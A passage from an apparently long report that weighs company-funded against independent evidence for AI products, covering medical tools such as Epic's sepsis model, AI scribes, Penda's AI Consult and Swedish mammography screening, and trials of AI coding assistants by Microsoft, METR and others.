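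At present, a study's design seems to predict its findings better than its funder does. Hamsa Bastani's group found harm when students had a plain chatbot, but she also co-wrote the Taiwanese trial that found a gain of 0.15 SD. In that trial both groups had an AI tutor, and the only difference was how it ordered the problems. Liu's two studies also point in opposite directions. In each case the researchers stayed the same, while the tool, the comparison and the pupils changed. Lawson and colleagues' counts fit this pattern too. Of the 14 comparisons that had plainly unequal conditions and either a clear winner or a tie, the ChatGPT group did better in 11. Only two comparisons had plainly equal conditions, and the ChatGPT group did better in one and worse in the other, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

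This finding is weaker than the one about teaching programmes. Wolf and colleagues could compare developers' and independent studies of the same programme, but nobody has yet done this for AI tools. Stanford's tables contain two trials of Google's tutoring models, both with Google as an author, and no independent trial of either. A reader who judges AI studies by their design alone will avoid most of the worst mistakes in this field, which academics made, but won't be able to tell whether a company ran other trials and never released them.

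## How good is the evidence that AI helps patients?

Unlike AI products sold to schools, a few medical ones have results from outside researchers that readers can compare with the company's figures. These include a hospital alarm, a note-taking program and an assistant for Kenyan clinics.

### From stored scans to healthier patients

Suppose a company builds software that spots collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Evidence that it helps patients has to climb a ladder of four steps:

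1. The software is accurate on stored X-rays, often from the hospitals whose images the company used to build it.
2. It stays accurate on X-rays from hospitals that took no part in building it, which may have other scanners and sicker patients. This is external validation.
3. Doctors who have the software diagnose or treat patients differently from doctors who don't.
4. Those patients live longer, recover faster or have fewer complications.

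A product can pass the first three steps and fail the last. For example, the software might mostly find small collapses that would heal on their own, so doctors would treat more people without making anyone better off. Companies often claim benefits without going through these steps. At a 2026 conference covered by Digital Health News, the researchers Jessica Morley and Joe Zhang said that AI firms present many benefits as an "automatic consequence of capability".

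### How many products get that far?

Antonissen and colleagues used a six-level scale, a more detailed version of this ladder, to record the highest level of published evidence for each radiology product they found on sale in Europe.

| Highest level of published evidence | 100 products, 2020 | 173 products, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% |
| The software is feasible or accurate | 18% | 35% |
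| It affects diagnosis, treatment, patients' health or costs | 18% | 31% |

A product needs only one study of whether radiologists read scans better with the software to count in the last row, so the share with evidence about patients' health is below 31%. Evidence also tends to be published after a product goes on sale. Among 85 products in both reviews, the share with no published evidence fell from 61% to 19%, so buyers in 2020 had less to go on than buyers do today. European rules require companies to have clinical evidence before they sell a product, but not to publish it.

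It is hard to tell how many products have passed external validation. About 41% of the newer papers used data from more than one centre, but some of those centres may have helped to build the software, and outsiders often can't check. *How do providers of artificial intelligence (AI) solutions propose and legitimize* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Gerritsen and colleagues, 2022) examined 393 radiology applications and found that companies disclosed the source of their training data for only 8%.

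In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not that it benefits patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023, 97% of which took this route. Study details were available for 368 of the 691, and only six of those studies were randomised trials.

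In the newest count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had results on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

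These figures are probably too low. Two-thirds of the European products had at least one published paper, and many companies sell the same product in both markets, so the share of American products with a paper is unlikely to be below 1%. Lunde seems to have counted mainly papers that could be tied to a registered trial, which would miss most studies of accuracy on stored scans. But even if ten times as many devices had evidence on patients' outcomes, they would make up only about 2% of the total.

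Many devices don't need such evidence. Software can be worth buying just because it measures the volume of a heart chamber faster than a technician does. But a company needs the evidence if it promises better care for patients. In the survey by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 31% of the claims were of this kind, including improved outcomes and lives saved. Companies most often backed their claims by naming partner institutions (75%) or legal approvals (72%), while 52% pointed to scientific evidence. A partnership shows that a hospital agreed to work with the company, and a 510(k) clearance shows that the product resembles an older one.

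The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026, and none of them used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). So buyers of the chatbots and note-taking programs that doctors now use don't have even the thin evidence that comes with clearance.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a few hours' delay can matter. Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with electronic records, sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Epic reported the model's accuracy as an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a patient who will develop sepsis higher than one who won't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

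Hundreds of hospitals had the sepsis model before outsiders published a large test of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) ran it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. A coin toss would score 0.5, so the model's advantage over chance was at most half of what its developer had claimed.

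At the alarm level that Wong and colleagues tested, the model flagged 33% of patients who developed sepsis and 17% of those who didn't. About 7% of patients developed sepsis, so among 1,000 patients, the alarm would sound for 23 of the 70 with sepsis and miss the other 47. It would also sound for about 158 of the 930 without sepsis. Roughly one in eight of the 181 alarms would be for a patient with sepsis.

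Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure may come from the cutoff time for counting scores. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began. When they also counted scores from the next three hours, the result rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. This difference can arise without anyone falsifying anything, but even an accurate alarm is nearly useless if it sounds when doctors are already treating the patient.

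Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune its sepsis model to their own patients before using it. In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported, citing company documents, that Epic was overhauling the model. Epic changed the data the model used and its definition of when sepsis starts, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own records before using it.

But a tool with poor accuracy may still help patients, so a hospital that looked only at the 0.63 might have ruled out a tool that helps. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent alerts from Epic's original model to doctors and a pharmacist for some patients and not for others. With alerts, the typical patient got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following month. However, the trial had only 598 patients,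 and having a pharmacist respond may have mattered as much as the model.

### Minutes saved on notes

AI note-taking programs, often called ambient scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Their makers mostly promise to save time. Microsoft has advertised that its program, DAX Copilot, saves clinicians five minutes per visit, a figure from its own survey of users.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the time spent on each note, using data from the records system. It randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of working. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than those working as usual. Doctors with DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that chance could easily explain.

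For a doctor who spends five minutes on a note, a 9.5% saving is about 30 seconds. That is an intention-to-treat figure, so it includes visits where doctors didn't use Nabla, and they used it in only about 30% of visits. If all the saving came from those visits, Nabla would cut the time per note by about a third, or a minute and a half. That is still well short of five minutes, which is all the time this doctor spends on a note.

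The survey may have measured something slightly different, since clinicians could have counted time saved elsewhere in the visit. Clinicians who keep using a program and answer its maker's survey are also likely to be the ones it suits. A doctor who finds notes less tiring may honestly overestimate the minutes saved.

A smaller trial found a larger effect. Afshar and colleagues (2025) gave a scribe made by Abridge to 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, in groups that started at different times. Time spent on documentation fell by about half an hour a day, or two minutes per patient for someone who sees 15 patients a day. The clinicians also reported less exhaustion, but they knew when they had the scribe, which can affect such answers. Together, the trials support the claim that some scribes save some doctors a modest amount of time, but neither shows that patients get better care.

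### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. In 2025 Penda introduced a version of its AI Consult tool that sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in each visit. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but they still make every decision.

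*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool in 15 clinics. Of the 18 authors, 17 worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and chose the doctors who judged the results.

The design was nevertheless much better than that of a typical company study. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool, which left 57 with it and 49 without. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They didn't know which clinicians had AI, or even that the study was about AI. (The paper's headline figure of 39,849 visits looks like a slip, since its two groups add up to 39,579.)

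| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The raters found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. When Korom and colleagues allowed for differences between clinicians and clinics, the results for diagnosis and treatment barely changed, but the reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant.

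The raters judged notes, however, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had 600 characters with AI and 490 without. Suppose a clinician asks whether a child has been vomiting but doesn't write down the answer. A rater may count that as an error, and a reminder to write it down removes the error without changing anything for the child. Fuller notes could therefore explain part of the large improvement in history-taking, but they are a weaker explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions, which the raters also found.

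OpenAI's models also rated the notes, and by their ratings treatment errors fell by 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that these models may give higher ratings to notes that clinicians wrote to meet a similar model's standards. To their credit, they led with the lower figure from the doctors' ratings.

The benefit also depended on how much Penda did to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, with an interval from −3% to 11%. Clinicians were ignoring many red warnings, and the software was slow. Penda then sped it up, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, coached people individually and told clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. A clinic that installs the tool and does none of this will probably get results closer to those of the first month.

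Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, and chance could explain the difference. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

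A second trial began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned the clinics' 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in it, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool. The trial was not fully independent, because two of its authors, who had also led the first study, held stock options in Penda. But the researchers registered the trial, and six Kenyan family doctors judged the outcomes.

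The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failed in 102 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 without it (2.0%), but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The direction can flip like this because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Suppose that at a clinic with sicker patients, 24 of 800 patients fail treatment with the tool (3%) and 8 of 200 fail without it (4%). At a second clinic, 3 of 200 fail with the tool (1.5%) and 16 of 800 fail without it (2%). The tool does better in both clinics, yet in total 27 of 1,000 patients fail with it and 24 of 1,000 fail without it. In the real trial, one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group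 and 401 to the other, while a second supplied 90 and 585, so the adjustment is sensible. But NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", and a listener would be unlikely to guess that more patients in the AI group had failed treatment.

The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but the trial was too small to detect a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Mateen works for PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, and is trying to bring the tool into wider use.

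The second trial's findings about the notes supported the first's. The Kenyan panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Yet Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in particular decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these groups of patients were small, but the contrast is what one would expect if the tool improved the notes more than the care.

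Visits were not longer this time, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, though the researchers did not plan that comparison in advance. The panel also judged 4% of 1,000 sampled red warnings to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

The results of OpenAI's study need little discounting for what they measured, because other researchers, with different raters and funding, found much the same thing. But "13% fewer treatment errors" is weak evidence that 13% fewer patients were harmed, and it would be weak whoever had paid for the study.

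### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for any AI product in medicine probably comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

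Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detection didn't bring more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to the outlet ecancer.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They matter because screening either missed them or came too early to find them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand that up to 20% more would be acceptable. The result therefore shows that screening with AI, which took less work, is not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. *Large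 Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) opens with a larger reduction of 16%, which is for invasive interval cancers only (75 with AI and 89 without). The trial's abstract presents that comparison as descriptive.

The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If AI had only caught cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the two numbers should be similar. Some of the other 65 or so may be cancers that would have appeared later, and finding those early could save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women with those cancers would have been treated unnecessarily. Only longer follow-up can show how many were of each kind, and chance may also account for part of the difference.

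The trial falls just short of the top of the ladder because it did not measure deaths. Its result also may not apply in countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, since using AI to replace a second reader is different from using it to assist the only one.

The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for the trial. None of them sells the software, Transpara, which is a commercial product of ScreenPoint Medical. But an author can have ties to a supplier that didn't fund the trial, and the abstract lists only the funders. A hospital should therefore read the full paper's declaration of interests before it calls the trial independent.

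Antonissen and colleagues cite this trial and a German study as signs of progress, but add that most such evidence comes from breast imaging. A company that sells software for brain scans can't use that evidence to show that its own product helps patients.

### Spin, and the missing comparison by funder

*Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, by Yuan and Tan, examined 423 studies of medical AI published in 2023. In 56%, the abstract's conclusion focused on statistically significant results. In 24%, the researchers recommended the tool for clinical practice without externally validating it in the same study.

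Some of their other measures are less convincing. They counted strong statements such as "clearly shows", which appeared in 71% of papers, but a strong statement isn't spin if the evidence is strong. They also counted qualifiers, including "might", as hinting at more than the data justify, although many researchers use the word to be careful. One person did most of the coding, and a second checked uncertain cases. The 24% is the most useful figure, because a reader can verify it without judging anyone's tone.

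The OpenAI study is candid overall, but its abstract puts a favourable spin on the results. The abstract gives the reductions in errors but leaves out that there was no clear difference for patients and that visits were longer, both of which the paper reports later. It also states that "all clinicians" with the tool thought it improved care, when 36 of the 57 had answered the survey. According to Devex, the headline about fewer errors was what spread, and *Time* magazine ran the story. Most people who heard of the study probably learned only what was in the abstract.

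We don't know whether companies do this more than academics. Yuan and Tan recorded each study's funding but did not report a comparison by funding. Antonissen and colleagues identified which radiology papers were independent of the vendor, but did not compare how favourable the two groups' results were. No adequate study seems to do for medical AI what Oostrom did for antidepressants. The radiology papers would be a good place to start, since Antonissen and colleagues have already sorted them.

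Until then, nobody can reliably estimate the size of sponsorship bias in this field. The sepsis model, DAX Copilot and AI Consult are too few for an estimate, and they aren't a fair sample. Researchers are more likely to test products that are widely used or that they already doubt, and a large failure gets more attention than a confirmation.

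## Do company and independent studies of AI at work disagree?

Both sellers and outsiders have run randomised trials of AI programming assistants, and the two best-known trials seem to contradict each other. A team from Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that AI cut the time for a programming task by more than half. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that AI made programmers slower.

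### Two trials of different work

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 95 freelance programmers, hired in 2022 just before GitHub put its Copilot assistant on general sale. One group had Copilot and the other did not. Both wrote the same simple web server, and programmers were paid more for finishing faster, from $20 up to $160. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it.

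METR's trial came three years later. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks for software they already maintained. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

| | Microsoft and GitHub, 2022 | METR, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95 freelancers | 16 developers with about five years on their project |
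| Work | One small program, written almost from scratch | 246 real tasks in large, mature projects |
| AI tool | Early Copilot, which suggested code | Mostly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Finished when | The code passed 12 automatic tests | The developer had also dealt with reviewers' comments |
| Time with AI | 55.8% less (interval 21% to 89%) | 19% more (interval 2% to 39%) |

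The difference between the two trials' results could come from the tasks, not from who ran them. A toy web server is short and probably resembles many examples in a model's training data. METR's developers worked on projects averaging over a million lines of code, and had far more information about them than any model did. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues, who ran the METR trial, say their result is compatible with large gains on small, new projects.

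The studies also measured different outcomes. Peng and colleagues did not measure code quality, so a sloppy program that passed the tests counted as finished. METR's task times included the time developers spent fixing what reviewers objected to.

Funding could still have played a part, because a company can choose a task that suits its product, just as drug makers chose doses and patients that suited their drugs. But nobody can tell from these two numbers how much it mattered. To find out, Microsoft or METR would have to repeat the other's trial.

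Funding alone doesn't explain other company results either. Becker and colleagues cite a randomised trial at Google, also on tasks set for the study, that found a 21% speedup. But Google, which sells AI coding tools, has also published a finding unfavourable to AI. Its 2024 report, cited by Farrag (2026) in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, linked a 25% rise in AI adoption to a 7.2% fall in the stability of software releases.

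Both trials also asked programmers how much AI had helped. METR's developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. The freelancers estimated the gain at 35% on average, below the measured 55.8%, though half of them had only watched a video of Copilot. So a company's survey of its users may understate the time saved as well as overstate it.

### METR tries again

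The tools in both trials are now old. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

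METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to join for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

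For example, suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. If the developer submits all ten, the trial shows that AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer withholds the five that AI would speed up, the trial shows no saving, even if it assigns tasks perfectly at random.

METR also had trouble measuring time, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Such errors could bias the result in either direction.

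Here an independent trial was probably biased against the product, though no one had a financial reason to bias it. METR does have an interest in the results, because it studies whether AI could speed up AI research, and evidence of rapid gains would make that work seem more urgent. Its view that the true gain in the second trial is larger than the measured one therefore deserves some scrutiny. But its 2025 result went against that interest, and it published the selection problems in enough detail for readers to judge them.

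### Newer studies count finished code

Since then, researchers have mostly used records of ordinary work. They usually count merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone has accepted.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's own engineers from January to April 2026. Early users of two coding agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, merged 24% more pull requests than expected from comparison with similar non-users (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain showed no clear sign of fading over the four months. The engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the figure measures the gain from adding an agent to existing AI tools.

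The engineers chose whether to use the agents. To check whether early users were already pulling ahead, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found no gain then (−1.1%, interval −10.6% to 8.6%). That makes an existing lead less likely, but some engineers could still have taken up an agent in January because they had a busy project starting. The same doubt applies more strongly to the finding that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days, because a week full of coding produces more pull requests and more days of use regardless of how much the agent helps.

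The study also compared the two products. Engineers merged 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks when they didn't, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI, so the gain measured for the seller's own product was about 2.2 times the gain for its rival's. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences and move them to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose all of this and say that their position may have shaped the study.

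This comparison needs a much larger discount than the 24% figure. Microsoft had given Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals first, and the analysis included only engineers who used one tool and not the other, so the two groups may have done quite different work. If Anthropic made the same comparison among its own staff and Claude Code won, the two companies' results would conflict, like those for the antipsychotic drugs that each beat the other.

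An academic study with a disappointing result has its own weaknesses. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied what happened when a US export-control order cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, and most of its users switched to a model with lower test scores. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to 4.3).

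But about 93% of these developers' pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to raise the share. In a sample, the developers had merged 95% of the requests themselves, mostly without anyone else's approval. Hua also found that merged requests per week rose 2.4% after six model upgrades, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%. That interval includes a gain of 10%, which would be well worth having, so the title is too strong. The study compared one model with another, so it is not evidence against Microsoft's 24%.

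Merged code is a doubtful measure of work done. Farrag cites records from more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose by 98% and the time spent reviewing them by 91%, but the organisations delivered software no faster. Lines of code are a worse measure. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take. They also took 19% longer, so they wrote about 24% more lines per hour worked (1.47 / 1.19 = 1.24), and a company that counted lines could have reported the trial as a gain.

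METR researcher Kwa (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before. That assumption is very uncertain, and Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion. Kwa has no Anthropic product to sell, but the estimate depends on the company's figure.

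### What the pooled studies leave out

A meta-analysis should help separate the effect of funding from the effect of the task. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, mentioned earlier, pools 14 studies of programmers' productivity published up to 2025 and finds an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations (interval 0.09 to 0.58).

The gain depends heavily on the setting. It was 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory gain was clearly above zero. Peng and colleagues' study is one of the seven laboratory experiments and METR's first trial is one of the four studies of open-source projects, so the contrast between their results fits this wider pattern. Two other laboratory experiments raised the overall average the most.

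The average effect on learning was 0.14 SD, and the true effect could easily be zero. Students did much better when they could use AI in the final exam (0.76 SD), and no better when they couldn't (−0.06 SD).

The reviewers judged that 59.3% of all the results had a higher risk of bias. On productivity, the higher-risk results averaged 0.50 SD and the lower-risk ones 0.08 SD, though chance could explain the difference. The reviewers put Peng and colleagues' study in the higher-risk group and METR's first trial in the lower-risk group. All seven laboratory studies are in the higher-risk group, so it is impossible to tell whether laboratory gains are large because the tasks are easy or because the studies are weak.

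Small studies of productivity, unlike those of learning, also tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. The reviewers found no evidence of missing studies when they used a second method, so they think the pattern may reflect real differences between settings.

They tested six possible explanations for the variation, including the setting, the programming language and whether the study was randomised, but they didn't test funding. Adding it would take an afternoon, but with only 14 studies it would probably be hard to separate the effect of funding from other differences between company and academic studies, such as their tasks and participants. Farrag's review warns of sponsorship bias in GitHub's studies of Copilot and treats industry reports as weaker evidence, but doesn't measure the bias.

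### The dispute at OpenAI

All of these studies were published, but OpenAI has been accused of becoming reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the company's economic research team, left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises WIRED's reporting, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had also left. WIRED's unnamed sources said the company preferred favourable findings, such as its report that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

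OpenAI denies suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that this work covers disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI need not avoid hard subjects, but that a company which puts AI into the world is expected to "take agency for the outcomes". That could mean that researchers who find a problem should also help to solve it, or that they should think about the company's position before they publish.

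Two other facts make the allegation more plausible but don't prove it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Chatterji reportedly answers to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for managing political damage. Miles Brundage, who led policy research, also complained about publishing constraints when he left in October 2024, though fairly mildly. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output, that it was hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was also disbanding Brundage's team.

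Most of the evidence comes from people who had left or would not give their names, and nobody has published a withheld paper. Cunningham now works at METR. In the paper on its first trial, published while Cunningham was still at OpenAI, METR thanks a Tom Cunningham for feedback, presumably the same person. Company and independent researchers therefore overlap more than the labels imply, though there is nothing improper in that.

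Even if all the allegations are true, they don't make any published OpenAI study wrong. AI may well save some users 40 to 60 minutes a day. The reliability of that figure depends partly on whether OpenAI timed people or asked them for estimates, since the results of the two methods differed by about 40 percentage points in METR's first trial. But if OpenAI may hold back bad news, the lack of an OpenAI paper showing large job losses is hardly evidence that no such losses exist.

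A company can benefit from a gloomy forecast, so making one does not prove that the company is candid. eWeek contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns that AI could automate much white-collar work. But in giving that warning, he also tells employers that the product is powerful. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation.

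### From one task to the whole economy

Claims about the economy usually take the result of a study of a few people and multiply it. Peng and colleagues, for example, end their paper by noting that 4.6 million Americans in computing and mathematical jobs earned $464.8 billion in 2021, about 2% of the US economy, and that a gain of 55.8% across the population would have a notable effect on growth. They give no total, but 55.8% of that pay is about $259 billion a year.

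That sum assumes that everyone in those jobs spends all day writing simple web servers. The table replaces the sum's assumptions one at a time. The 21% is from Google's trial, and the other two replacements are invented.

| Assumption in the simple sum | Replacement | Saving that remains |
|---|---|---|
| These workers do nothing but write code | They write code for a third of their time | $86 billion |
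| Real code speeds up as much as the toy server | It speeds up by 21% | $33 billion |
| Everyone uses the tool | 60% do | $20 billion |

No single replacement is extreme, but together they remove more than 90% of the benefit because the errors multiply. An optimist could object that today's agents save far more than 21%, and may be right. The two sides can then argue about that number and look for a trial that measures it, instead of arguing about whether to trust Microsoft.

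The sum also assumes that an hour saved is worth as much as an hour worked. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People use AI to build things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive display of data that isn't important to the project. Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see the work of only two, and judged that both had overstated the value of their work.

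Some forecasts are based on measures that are not benefits. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an economic analysis of Copilot, relies on how often programmers accept Copilot's suggestions. It calls the rise in that rate over several months a "breakthrough finding" and strong evidence of greater productivity. But programmers can accept a suggestion and then spend an hour repairing it. Consultancies' figures also need care. Farrag cites a McKinsey experiment in which programmers finished tasks "up to" twice as fast, which is the best case, not the average.

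Forecasts that AI will cut greenhouse-gas emissions have the same structure, with more steps. Suppose a cloud company says AI could cut the world's emissions by 5%. It might have assumed that AI can help in industries responsible for 40% of emissions, that it cuts emissions by 25% at each site that adopts it, and that half of all sites do (0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.05). If the saving per site is really 10% and a fifth of sites adopt it, the total falls to 0.8%. The company could have good evidence for the 40%, evidence from a single successful factory for the 25%, and no evidence for the 50%.

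A reader should then ask what the total leaves out. Data centres use electricity, so their emissions must be subtracted from the saving. People may use more transport or heating if it becomes cheaper. Some of the factories would have become more efficient anyway, with ordinary control software. "AI" can mean a program that adjusts a cooling system or a chatbot that writes emails, so a saving from the first is not evidence of a saving from the second, even if the same company sells both.

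An environmental group that campaigns against new data centres should have to show where its 10% came from, just as the cloud company should for its 25%.

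## Who can test AI products independently, and who pays?

METR has no coding assistant to sell, but it chose the kind of work and the measure for its own trial, just as Microsoft and GitHub did. The word "independent" usually means only that the evaluator didn't make the product. A company can influence a study in other ways, so readers need to know who controlled each part of it:

- the product and the test sites, since a company can put forward its best product and its keenest customers
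- the evaluator, who may hope for another contract
- the outcome, such as a state exam or the company's own quiz
- the comparison, which could be ordinary teaching, a rival product or no help at all
- the data, especially the records of who used the product
- the money
- the decision to publish

Who controls publication probably matters most, because unpublished trials seem to account for much of the sponsorship effect in antidepressant research. An evaluator whom a company pays but can't stop from publishing may deserve more trust than a government panel that sees only the studies the company sends it.

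Some studies meet only part of the list. In the Tennessee study of Coursemojo, LXD Research (2025) compared six schools that used the product with six that didn't. The outside evaluator and the state test are strengths, but the report is on Coursemojo's website, and in it LXD Research praises the product for avoiding "isolated screen time". A district would still want to know who picked the six comparison schools and whether Coursemojo could have withheld a bad result.

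Two larger arrangements take different approaches to "independent" testing. Accelerate, a US non-profit, commissioned studies of AI tools in the 2025-26 school year. In England, the Department for Education paid for an EdTech Evidence Board to review companies' evidence.

| Who controls it? | Accelerate, 2025-26 | England's evidence board pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Accelerate, from those whose makers were willing | Companies that took part |
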